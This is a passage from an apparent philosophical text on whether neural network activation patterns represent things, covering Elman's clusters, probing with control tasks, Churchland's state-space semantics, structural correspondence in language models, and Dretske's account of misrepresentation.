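The 1991 experiment used a vocabulary of 23 items and a grammar with relative clauses. To predict "feed" rather than "feeds" in "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network has to preserve the information that "boys" is plural while it processes "Mary chases". Elman used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the hidden patterns varied most, and concluded that the patterns encoded grammatical relations and the nesting of clauses. He stressed that some properties of a word depend on its sentence. "Window" is always a noun, but it is the subject of "The window broke" and the object of "The boy broke the window". Averaging all the patterns for a word, as in the NETtalk analysis, would hide these differences.

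Thornton's warning concerns the categories in Elman's 1990 experiment. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had shown that similar categories could be found without a network. Using a large body of text from electronic discussion groups, they counted how often particular words occurred just before and after each common word, then clustered words with similar counts. According to Thornton, the results closely resembled Elman's clusters and in some cases improved on them.

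For example, suppose the text consists of four sentences: "cats chase dogs", "dogs chase cats", "boys feed dogs" and "boys feed cats". "Cats" begins a sentence once, ends a sentence twice, comes before "chase" once, and follows "chase" and "feed" once each. "Dogs" has exactly the same counts, so the procedure groups the two words immediately, without using any information about animals. It leaves out "chase", which always stands between two nouns.

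Thornton concluded that analyses like Elman's tell us mainly about the statistics of the training data, rather than about the network. That goes too far, because much of the information in a text never affects a network trained on it. Finch and Chater showed that the information is in the text, but we need the cluster analysis to show that this network had learned this regularity and arranged its patterns accordingly. Thornton also acknowledged that the finding concerned one domain and one type of network, and that natural categories may themselves rest on statistical regularities.

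The warning applies much more strongly to claims about what a particular cluster represents. A cluster containing "boy", "girl" and "cat" could represent animate things, but the network could have formed the same cluster if it represented only a class of words that occur before certain verbs. The two coincided in Elman's training sentences because he generated them from a grammar that determined which nouns could go with which verbs. The match between the clusters and our category of animate things is real, but it doesn't show that the clusters are about animate things rather than word order.

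### Mutual information

A tree shows that patterns fall into groups, but does not give a measure of how closely they go with a property. The standard measure is mutual information, which is the average reduction in our uncertainty about one thing when we learn another. For an activation pattern H and a property Y it is

I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) log₂ [p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y))]

where the sum runs over every combination of a pattern h and a value y, and p(h, y) is how often they occur together. Suppose that half of 100 letters are vowels, and that a hidden unit is active for 45 of the 50 vowels and 5 of the 50 consonants. Before we look at the unit, our uncertainty about whether a letter is a vowel is one bit, the same as for the toss of a coin. Once we know whether the unit is active, it falls to 0.47 bits on average. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits. It would be one bit if the unit were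 a perfect guide and zero if it were useless.

High mutual information is easy to get. A hidden layer can't carry more information about a property Y than the input does, but even an untrained network with random weights usually gives different inputs different patterns, and its hidden layer then carries all of the input's information about Y. So we can't conclude from high mutual information that training made a layer represent anything. Relabelling the values of Y also leaves the measure unchanged.

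### Probes and control tasks

Probes are meant to measure whether a simple classifier can recover a property from a hidden pattern. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives an example in which the network is ELMo, a language model of the time, and the property is a word's part of speech. The researchers keep the network's weights fixed, run it on sentences and record its hidden pattern h for each word. People have labelled each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A linear probe computes the tag scores Ah + b and converts them into probabilities. Each row of A is a direction, so the probe looks for one direction per tag. Training adjusts A and b using nearly 40,000 sentences, and the researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on other sentences.

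The linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right, but this doesn't by itself show that the patterns encode parts of speech, because the probe is also a trained model and might have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the pattern for "walk" as a verb. Such a probe needs only to identify the word and assign its usual tag, and it would get "She took a walk" wrong. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from patterns that preserve all the information in the input.

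Their solution is a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it throughout. If "walk" draws the tag for a preposition, it counts as a preposition everywhere, in the training sentences and in the test. These tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing the tag for each word. Selectivity is then the difference between the two accuracies:

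selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes with a hidden layer of their own. On the first layer of ELMo they obtained these results, in per cent for the accuracies and percentage points for selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
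| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it did almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was worse at memorizing random tags, so its accuracy depends more on how the patterns are organized. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

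*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind the control task. Its method uses a learned prompt to get labels from the language model itself, without a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper pointed the other way. The paper suggests that control accuracy does not depend only on the probe. This is plausible, because a random tag depends only on which word it is assigned to, and the activation pattern for a word usually contains that information. A high control score may therefore partly reflect information that the network encodes.

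Recent work still relies on selectivity, sometimes with too much confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is right that low selectivity leaves us unable to tell whether a probe has used spurious features. But it also takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", and a control task can only rule out the shortcut it imitates. Assigning random tags to words tests whether a probe has memorized words, and a probe could pass that test while relying on some other property that happens to correlate with the label.

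*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a successful answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another on AUROC, where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. This makes position an unlikely explanation for the probes' success, but the controls don't rule out other differences that may exist between successful and failed states at the same position.

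### A test with programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control that addresses the question of meaning more directly. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on text about Karel, a simulated robot in an eight-by-eight grid. A Karel program is a series of commands drawn from a set of five: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The model learned to predict this text token by token, and by the end of training it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

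Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's hidden layers tracked the robot's situation partway through a program, which the training text never showed. While the model wrote a program, they recorded its hidden-layer activation patterns, averaged over all layers, and ran the unfinished program to see where it had taken the robot. They then trained probes to predict from these patterns which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting place and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1% and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%. Over the second half of training, these scores and the model's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

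(Jin and Rinard call the probe's score "semantic content". In their usage this is a measure of how much a probe can recover. It doesn't imply that the pattern can be correct or incorrect.)

They also found some evidence that the patterns anticipated commands the model had not yet written. Two steps ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3%, slightly better than the 75.6% from knowing the robot's true present state and assuming that nothing would change. This evidence is modest, because one step ahead the same assumption scored 83.9% and the probe only 79.2%.

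The gap between the linear probe and the larger ones raises Hewitt and Liang's objection that the hidden patterns may have merely recorded the starting grids and the commands so far, while the larger probes learned to work out the robot's position from that record. Jin and Rinard reasoned that, if this were so, a new probe should be able to learn a different interpretation of the same record just as easily. For instance, "move" could now turn the robot right and "turn right" could move it forward. The programs and the hidden patterns would stay the same, but the robot would end up in different places. Probes trained on alternative interpretations were less accurate, which suggests that the model had already partly interpreted the commands in the original way.

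The control depends on the choice of alternative interpretation. If the alternative were harder to compute than the original, any probe would do worse on it, whatever the hidden patterns contained. An alternative can also be too similar to the original. If "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings, the robot follows the mirror image of its original path, except where obstacles or the edge of the grid interfere. A probe could then recover much of the new path from patterns that represent the original one.

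Jin and Rinard's control changes the relations among the states, so that a command that used to change the robot's position now changes its direction. The reinterpretation argument keeps all the relations and changes only what we take the programs to be about. If we said they were about a crane in a warehouse, with crates for markers and pillars for obstacles, every probe would have the same score, so the experiment gives us no reason to prefer the robot interpretation.

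It isn't clear that this matters for Jin and Rinard's own claim. They use "meaning" in the formal sense from computer science, where the meaning of a program is the sequence of states it goes through. A robot and a crane that go through corresponding states fit that structure equally well. If the hidden patterns represent only the structure, the two readings do not really compete, and the control has ruled out the important rival view that the patterns contain nothing but text. The claim that the patterns are about a robot needs further evidence. It is hard to see where that evidence could come from for this model, because there was no robot, only descriptions of grids.

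### Drawing conclusions from a probe

A successful probe with suitable controls establishes that a layer contains information about a property, in a form that a classifier as powerful as the probe can use, at least for inputs like those in the test. Comparing it with the same probe on an untrained network can show that training contributed to the result. The probe's success matters because it rules out the possibility that a researcher merely imagined the association after looking at a few examples. It also identifies a layer for further tests and, if the probe is linear, a direction within that layer.

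A probe can fail even when the network has the information, because the information may be in another layer or in a form the probe can't read. With only linear probes, Jin and Rinard would have recovered much less of the robot's state.

The probe is also an addition to the network, so it can succeed even if the rest of the network doesn't use the information. And since the researcher supplies the labels, a probe can't distinguish the labelled property from another that always accompanies it. In the horse network, for example, a probe for horses would also respond to a cow, because the cow produces the same pattern.

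The probe would then be wrong about the cow, but the network might not be. The same uncertainty affects the 2.8% of tags that Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got wrong. ELMo may have misrepresented the word's part of speech in some of those cases, and the probe may have misread a correct pattern in others. The patterns may also not be about parts of speech, in which case ELMo made no mistakes of this kind. A probe's accuracy measures how often its output matches the researcher's labels, and we can't treat a mismatch as the network's error until we know what its patterns are supposed to represent.

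## How rich the association must be

A probe for horses can show that a layer separates horses from other animals, but that is only one of the distinctions zoologists draw. A richer association would preserve more of them. For example, the distances between patterns might reflect how closely the animals are related, with the horse's pattern closer to the donkey's than to the dog's, and the dog's closest to the wolf's.

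Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. It needs a mapping m that pairs each pattern with a thing, a relation R among the patterns and a relation S among the things, such that for any patterns a and b

R(a, b) if and only if S(m(a), m(b))

The two relations can differ in kind. R might be "lies close to", in a space of activations, while S is "shares a recent ancestor with". Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that exploiting such correspondences is one of the key features that make a mechanism a clear case of representation, and that such representations differ significantly from detectors. The boldest version is that a rich enough structure would itself give each pattern its meaning.

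### Churchland's state-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed the best-known theory of this kind for neural networks. He held that a pattern's meaning depends on where it lies in the layer's space of possible patterns, or "state space". Two of his critics, Fodor and Lepore (1999), discuss his example of a space for faces in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. Each dimension stands for a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and a face's position on that dimension shows how much of the property it has. Similar faces therefore lie close together. Churchland drew three dimensions for simplicity, but thought our own space for faces probably has at least twenty.

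Churchland later stopped relying on the axes. In a 1998 passage quoted in Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he makes a point's content depend on its position relative to all the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. This is an improvement for the horse network. The older account would build the meaning of the horse's pattern from whatever the two hidden units stand for, and we found no ordinary word for what the first unit responds to. The newer account needs only the pattern's distances from the others and whatever connects the patterns to animals.

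The theory also fits some psychological evidence. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that it would explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, why they recognize a word faster after a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

### Comparing networks of different build

In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that Churchland had not explained when two people, or two networks, have the same state space. Distance is undefined between a pattern of two numbers and a pattern of three, so we can't ask whether a network with two hidden units and a network with three put horses in the same place. Equal numbers of units would not help much, because the first unit in one network need not respond to the same features as the first unit in another. If a pattern gets its meaning from its place in the state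 space, and we can't compare places across networks, the theory gives us no way to tell whether two people ever have the same thought.

Laakso and Cottrell's answer was to compare distances instead of positions. They gave two networks the same m stimuli, recorded the hidden patterns and calculated the distance between every pair of patterns within each network. This produces two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, d and e, and the similarity of the networks is the correlation between them:

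r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²]

Here d̄ and ē are the average distances. A value of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such tendency. In the horse network, the distances are 0.50 (horse to goldfish), 0.52 (goldfish to dog) and 1.00 (horse to dog). If a network with three hidden units gives 0.30, 0.35 and 0.62 for the same pairs, then r = 0.99, even though its patterns have three numbers and the horse network's have two. Rotating all the patterns, shifting them together or doubling their scale would not change r.

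Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample they had instrument readings of its light at a series of wavelengths. Four groups of networks received the samples in different codes, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. One code scaled 12 of the readings to numbers between 0 and 1, another wrote them as 96 binary digits, and a third spread each reading over five units. The "sequential" code left out the light altogether and gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. (This was more informative than it sounds, because the list went through the colours one after another.)

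In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and five networks with different starting weights learned each code. The correlations were all above 0.87 between networks with the same code, above 0.8 between networks with different light-based codes, and somewhat lower between the light-based and sequential networks.

The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used two codes, one with all 61 light readings and one that was a variant of the sequential code. Networks with only one or two hidden units failed to learn. The others gave these results:

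| Comparison | Mean correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| between light-reading networks of different sizes | 0.934 |
| between sequential networks of different sizes | 0.934 |
| between light-reading networks and their own inputs | 0.232 |
| between sequential networks and their own inputs | 0.333 |
| between light-reading and sequential networks | about 0.3 |

Networks of different sizes therefore arranged the samples in almost the same way and did not simply copy the arrangement of their inputs. In a longer article in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared the rank order of the distances instead. According to Shea, they again found that networks with at least three hidden units arranged the samples alike. Churchland called their work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, and it does answer the claim that nobody can compare such networks.

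The agreement is less surprising, because all the networks had the same five target outputs. As with NETtalk, training on those targets should push samples of one colour together in the layer that feeds the output. The last row of the table is awkward for Churchland. Both groups of networks learned to sort the same samples under the same five names, yet they arranged them very differently. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this difference mainly to shorter training. If a pattern's place among the others determined its meaning, the two groups' patterns for red would differ considerably in meaning. It seems more natural to say that the patterns had the same contents in different arrangements.

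Shea's theory allows this. He treats a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for two networks to have the same contents, provided that their patterns form clusters and they learned to give the same outputs for the same samples. He does not treat it as necessary, because clusters with the same contents could be in different places in the two networks. He gives structure a much smaller role than Churchland did, since the distances only sort patterns into clusters and are not part of what a cluster represents.

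Fodor and Lepore replied that Laakso and Cottrell had compared the wrong kind of space. Each axis of a neural space is the activity level of a neuron or unit, whereas each axis of a semantic space is a property, so a position in a semantic space describes what something is like. They think that explaining how two brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states is like explaining how jets and diesels can both be engines, and that it has nothing in particular to do with meaning unless someone can show that similar states must have similar contents.

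Shea answers that they are still assuming Churchland's older view that each unit contributes its own dimension of meaning. This is fair, but part of the objection survives. Laakso and Cottrell could match a pattern in one network with a pattern in another only because they had labelled each pattern by the colour sample that produced it. The distances then showed that the networks arranged the samples alike, but not what made a pattern stand for its sample.

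### Similarity and reference

Fodor and Lepore also argue that a measure of similar meaning would be of little use even if we had one. A theory of meaning should specify what has to be the case for a thought to be true. The thought that Nixon is dead, for example, is true if and only if Nixon is dead. But if the theory specifies only that a pattern has a content similar to *dead*, the pattern might apply to someone comatose on their deathbed, since that is quite similar to being dead. The thought could then be true while Nixon was alive. Unlike expressions with the same meaning, expressions with similar meanings usually don't apply to the same things.

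Similar things are also always similar in some respect, and the respect can change from one comparison to the next. A leopard resembles a cat because both are felines, and it resembles an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat doesn't resemble an explosion. Fodor and Lepore conclude that similarity alone can't explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. They also think similarity is too coarse to explain behaviour, because a landscape with a tiger in it can look very much like one without, and a good deal of cognition serves to tell the two apart.

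A connectionist could reply that networks draw such distinctions all the time. In a layer with thousands of units, two patterns can be close overall and still be far apart along the one direction that affects the output. But a connectionist who gives this reply concedes that overall distance is not what matters, and we would then need to know what connects that direction with tigers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most connectionists who favour similarity-based accounts reject many of the assumptions behind standard theories of meaning. They hope to develop an alternative that still fits the facts about human language. Fodor and Lepore object that promising such an alternative asks people to accept a theory they cannot yet examine.

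Churchland's later theory is richer because it adds causal relations to the environment. Fodor and Lepore ask what structure then contributes. If causal relations to red things can make part of the space be about redness, causal relations to dogs could make a pattern be about dogs in the same way, and its distances from other patterns would not be needed to explain its content. This doesn't refute a theory that requires both causes and structure, but such a theory needs to explain why causes are not enough.

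### Collateral information

Another difficulty is how much structure two systems must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Calvo Garzón (2003) an objection known as the collateral information challenge. Two people have very different information about their grandmothers, including their names, ages, appearance and character. If the meaning of a concept depends on its relations to everything else a person knows, their patterns for "grandmother" will be far apart, and the theory implies that they mean quite different things by the word.

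Fodor and Lepore give a smaller example, in which one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara. It would be absurd to deny that their concepts of Nebraska are similar because of this difference alone, but Churchland's geometry provides no rule for how many such differences similar concepts can have.

Laakso and Cottrell's results don't help here, because all their networks learned from the same samples. Calvo Garzón argues, as Shea reports, that networks would almost certainly arrive at different arrangements if they learned from different samples, or from the same samples in a different order. Shea replies that a theory can treat sameness of content as a limiting case, which two networks would reach if they scored a perfect 1 on the later, rank-order version of the test. The theory can accept that no two systems reach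 this limit in practice and use similarity to explain what they have in common. That makes the theory coherent, but it still needs an account of how similar is similar enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves the problem open and notes that it affects any theory that defines meaning by functional relations among brain states.

The objection is a reason not to require as much structure as possible, because the more of a subject's structure a pattern must preserve to be about it, the fewer systems can have patterns about the same subject.

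### Newman's objection

Structure alone may determine almost nothing about the things that have it, according to a much older argument. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell proposed that what we know of the physical world beyond perception is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would hardly be knowledge at all, because any collection of things can be organized to have a given structure if it has the right number of members.

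We can pair the patterns for the horse, the goldfish and the dog with a teaspoon, a bus and a violin, in that order, and define a relation S that holds between two of these objects when their paired patterns lie less than 0.6 apart. S then holds between the teaspoon and the bus, and between the bus and the violin, but not between the teaspoon and the violin. S corresponds perfectly to the relation "lies less than 0.6 apart", so if a correspondence were enough for content, the network would represent a teaspoon.

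A correspondence is much harder to find if we rule out relations such as S, which exist only because we defined them from the patterns, and allow only relations of independent interest, such as similarity of hue or distance in miles. But this restriction adds something to structure, because structure alone doesn't determine which relations to allow. Even with the restriction, there can be more than one correspondence.

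### Four colours on a circle

Suppose a layer of two units has the pattern (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for yellow, (−1, 0) for green and (0, −1) for blue. The patterns lie on a circle, in the same order as the colours on a simple colour wheel. Neighbouring patterns are √2 (about 1.41) apart, and opposite patterns are 2 apart.

We can assign four names to four patterns in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. An assignment preserves all the distances if it puts red opposite green, since yellow is then opposite blue. Red can go in any of the four places, green must go opposite, and yellow can go in either of the two places left. That gives 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 assignments, including the original:

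| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | yellow | green | blue |
| yellow | green | blue | red |
| green | blue | red | yellow |
| blue | red | yellow | green |
| red | blue | green | yellow |
| yellow | red | blue | green |
| green | yellow | red | blue |
| blue | green | yellow | red |

The distances give us no reason to prefer any of these rows to the others.

Now add orange at (0.87, 0.50), which is on the circle 30 degrees from red and 60 degrees from yellow. It is 0.52 from red, 1.00 from yellow, 1.73 from blue and 1.93 from green. There are 120 ways to assign five names to five patterns, but only the original preserves every distance. Just one pair of patterns is 0.52 apart and just one is 1.00 apart, so the pattern that belongs to both pairs must be orange, and this determines the other four. (If orange were exactly halfway between red and yellow, a second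 assignment would survive, in which red changes places with yellow and green with blue.)

Most real subjects are full of irregularities like this one, so a structuralist can reasonably claim that richness helps. It helps less when the match is only approximate. If we leave orange where it is, 30 degrees from the pattern for red, and again exchange red with yellow and green with blue, four of the five names are wrong, but the distances still correlate at 0.86 with the correct ones. That is about as high as the correlations Laakso and Cottrell found between networks with different light-based codes.

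Even an exact match does not determine what the patterns are about. Twelve, one, three, six and nine o'clock lie at the same angles on a clock face as our five patterns, so the patterns fit five times of day as well as five colours. The asymmetry determines which pattern goes with which colour only if something else has already established that the patterns are about colours. Similarly, the fact that canaries sing prevented us from exchanging birds with fish in the Rumelhart network, but it did not rule out the repair firm.

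### Colour, direction, space and time in language models

These limits matter for language models because researchers have found a surprising amount of the world's structure in models that learned only from text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) surveys several of these findings. Even in early models, words with similar meanings had vectors close together. Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that some differences between vectors also matched relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen".

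Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the patterns that colour terms produced in three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the colours' positions in CIELAB. CIELAB is a system of three coordinates designed so that distances reflect how different colours look to people. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, and Williams describes it as modest but statistically significant. An approximate match like this is compatible with many wrong assignments, as the four-colour example shows.

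Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether models could use such structure. Their prompts contained a few examples, such as a text grid with the correct word for a position in it, or a colour's numerical code with its name. They then tested the models on related words, for instance "right" after examples of "left". The smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, generalized to several words the prompt had not covered.

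In one control, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole scheme, so that each word had a new value but kept its relations to the other words. The largest model could still learn the rotated schemes, but it did much worse when they assigned the values at random. We should expect this if the model had learned the relations among the words but nothing that fixed their orientation. A rotated colour circle is one of the eight assignments in the table above, and the examples in the prompt were enough to pick it out. However, the experiment measured the model's answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the hidden layers.

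Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on hidden-layer activation patterns from the Llama 2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of named places, and the dates of historical figures, creative works and news headlines. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, but only about 36% for places within New York City.

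Gurnee and Tegmark also left whole countries or states out of the probes' training data. The probes then tended to place the missing region roughly correctly relative to other places, but not at its actual coordinates. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the layout came from the model, while the probe had memorized how to convert it into degrees. As with directions and colours, the model seems to have contained the relations, while people supplied the link to a particular coordinate system.

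### Convergence between models

If very different kinds of models arrived at the same structure, that might be evidence that they had all found the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One of their tests used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each caption, they found the ten other captions with the closest patterns in a language model, and for the matching picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest patterns in an image model. The score was the proportion of these neighbours that the two models had in common. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

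Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues found a similar trend in brain recordings. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, they report that larger language models' activation patterns are more similar in structure to people's neural responses.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as models get larger. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this growth, many of the similarities that had supported the convergence hypothesis disappeared. Some more modest, local agreement remained, so the correction does not show that convergence is an illusion, but it removes much of the support for the claim that all large models are approaching a single structure.

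Landau and Keren object that the measurements compare how two systems organize their inputs, which can't explain why a pattern has one content and not another. This objection would apply even if the agreement were perfect. The results are compatible with the much weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Laakso and Cottrell's method has the same limit, since it can show that two systems arrange samples alike but not that they represent them.

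Neuroscientists have had related trouble with such comparisons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain activity, but it's hard to say which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a recording. They avoided the problem by comparing the distances between patterns within each system. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues have since shown that two systems can score as similar on this measure without working in the same way. Researchers can therefore draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism, which may explain why some studies of vision contradict each other.

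### Correspondences that a system exploits

Williams accepts that there are correspondences between language models and the world, but he denies that finding one is enough to establish what a model represents. It could be a coincidence, or a by-product of another correspondence that explains the model's performance. For example, people use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words partly mirror the relations among colours. A model whose patterns matched those statistics would also match the colours to some extent, even if only the match with the words affected how well it performed.

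Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Structuralists commonly require this, and *Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski 2025) also discusses representation in terms of mechanisms that exploit structural similarity. Williams's standard example is the set of place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections to each other and to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can use these connections to find a short path to a goal when the rat is not moving along it. The rat then succeeds because the relations among the cells match the relations among the places.

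Williams draws on Shea's later work to divide exploitation into two conditions. One is that later processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the patterns. Slight differences in colour among neurons might happen to match some relation among nearby objects, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Similarly, in a network without anything like the attention heads that Mallory describes, the distances between activation patterns could have no effect on later processing.

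Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on questions about capital cities. They identified a vector that certain layers added to the pattern when a model moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to a pattern that would have produced "China" tended to make the model answer "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is evidently more complicated, but the result suggests that some differences between patterns affect a model's answers. Whether models are sensitive to other relations, such as distance in general, is a separate question for each relation.

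The other condition is that the system's success must depend on how closely the internal relations match the external ones. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the brain might even be sensitive to the distances between its patterns. But the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

These conditions rule out interpretations that structure alone could not. If our layer with five patterns belonged to a machine that sorted paint, how well it sorted would depend on the patterns' match with hues, not with times of day. The clock, the teaspoon and the bus would no longer be candidates for what the patterns represent. The conditions also suggest that an association must preserve as much structure as the system's success depends on, but need not include everything anyone knows about the subject. Two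 paint-sorting machines could then have patterns for the same colours even if one had seen many more shades of blue.

The second condition is harder to apply to language models, because it isn't obvious what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków and that most people have not heard. "Warsaw" is now a mistake if a model's task is to name the capital, but still a good answer if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks a model's training determines which task it has, and that next-token training alone therefore sets only the goal of producing probable text.

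Even a model with only that goal could achieve it by using facts about the world. For example, it could start from the real relation between countries and capitals and then adjust for the mistakes a particular writer is likely to make. It could also rely entirely on relations among words. Williams proposes to separate these possibilities by looking for cases in which word statistics don't match the facts. "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could then alter a layer to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change made the model more successful.

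In 2023 Chen and colleagues came close to this test by changing how well two models' activation patterns matched real geography, but they did not compare the effect with that of changing how well the activations matched patterns of words. They also scored the models on whether their answers were true, although both had been trained only to predict text. Williams concludes that text-trained models may represent parts of the world through structural correspondences, but that existing experiments have not established this for any of them.

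## How training could make a pattern right or wrong about something

A model can succeed or fail only relative to some standard. An activation pattern with semantic content also needs a standard, because a pattern that is about something can be wrong about it. A correlation between the pattern and that thing doesn't provide this standard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes what it calls the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. This theory leaves no room for error. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If their "cat" state means whatever causes it, then it means *cat or crumpled paper*, and they have made no mistake. Every other apparent error would also add an item to the content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because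 the theory gives the state an "or" content when it should mean only *cat*.

The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. If a friend's talk of his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, the theory implies that Scott's "cat" state is partly about talk of dogs.

Measures of association also fail to distinguish correct representation from misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But its states carry as much information about location as anyone else's.

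Christiansen and Chater raise this problem for connectionism. People who have the concept of a person still sometimes mistake shadows at night for a person, or fail to see a dark figure in the bushes. If a concept's content is whatever the concept correlates with, these mistakes would show that it was never the concept of a person.

### Fixing the content during learning

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that only the correlations in the learning period determine content. Errors are then possible afterwards.

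Suppose someone trains a network on 1,000 daylight photographs, 400 of which show a person. After training, the hidden patterns for those 400 form a cluster, P, and the patterns for the other 600 lie outside it. The trainer then freezes the weights and runs the network on 200 photographs taken at night. Of these, 80 show a person, 30 show shadows in the shape of a person, and 90 show neither. The network produces a pattern in P for all 80 people, for 27 of the shadows and for none of the rest. Here is how often P would be correct, by its presence or absence, on three views of its content:

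| Supposed content of P | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| person | 1,000 of 1,000 | 173 of 200 |
| person or pattern of shadows | 1,000 of 1,000 | 197 of 200 |
| whatever produces P | 1,000 of 1,000 | 200 of 200 |

If all correlations count, the last row has the best score, as it would for any network. On Dretske's proposal, only the daylight column counts, so P could mean *person* and be wrong about 27 shadows.

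Christiansen and Chater object that the daylight column gives no reason to prefer any row over the others. Any finite training set fits many properties that differ on other inputs. Each of the 200 night photographs could fall inside or outside the concept, so there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) ways to extend the daylight classification to those photographs alone. They conclude that the concept the network has formed depends on how it generalizes. The 27 shadows would then show that it had never learned the concept of a person, rather than that it had learned and misapplied it.

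They are right that the correlations in the training set can't determine the content. Their appeal to how the network generalizes is less secure, because it assumes that if one set of correlations doesn't determine the content, a larger set must. Some other fact about training might determine it, such as why the photographs had the labels they had.

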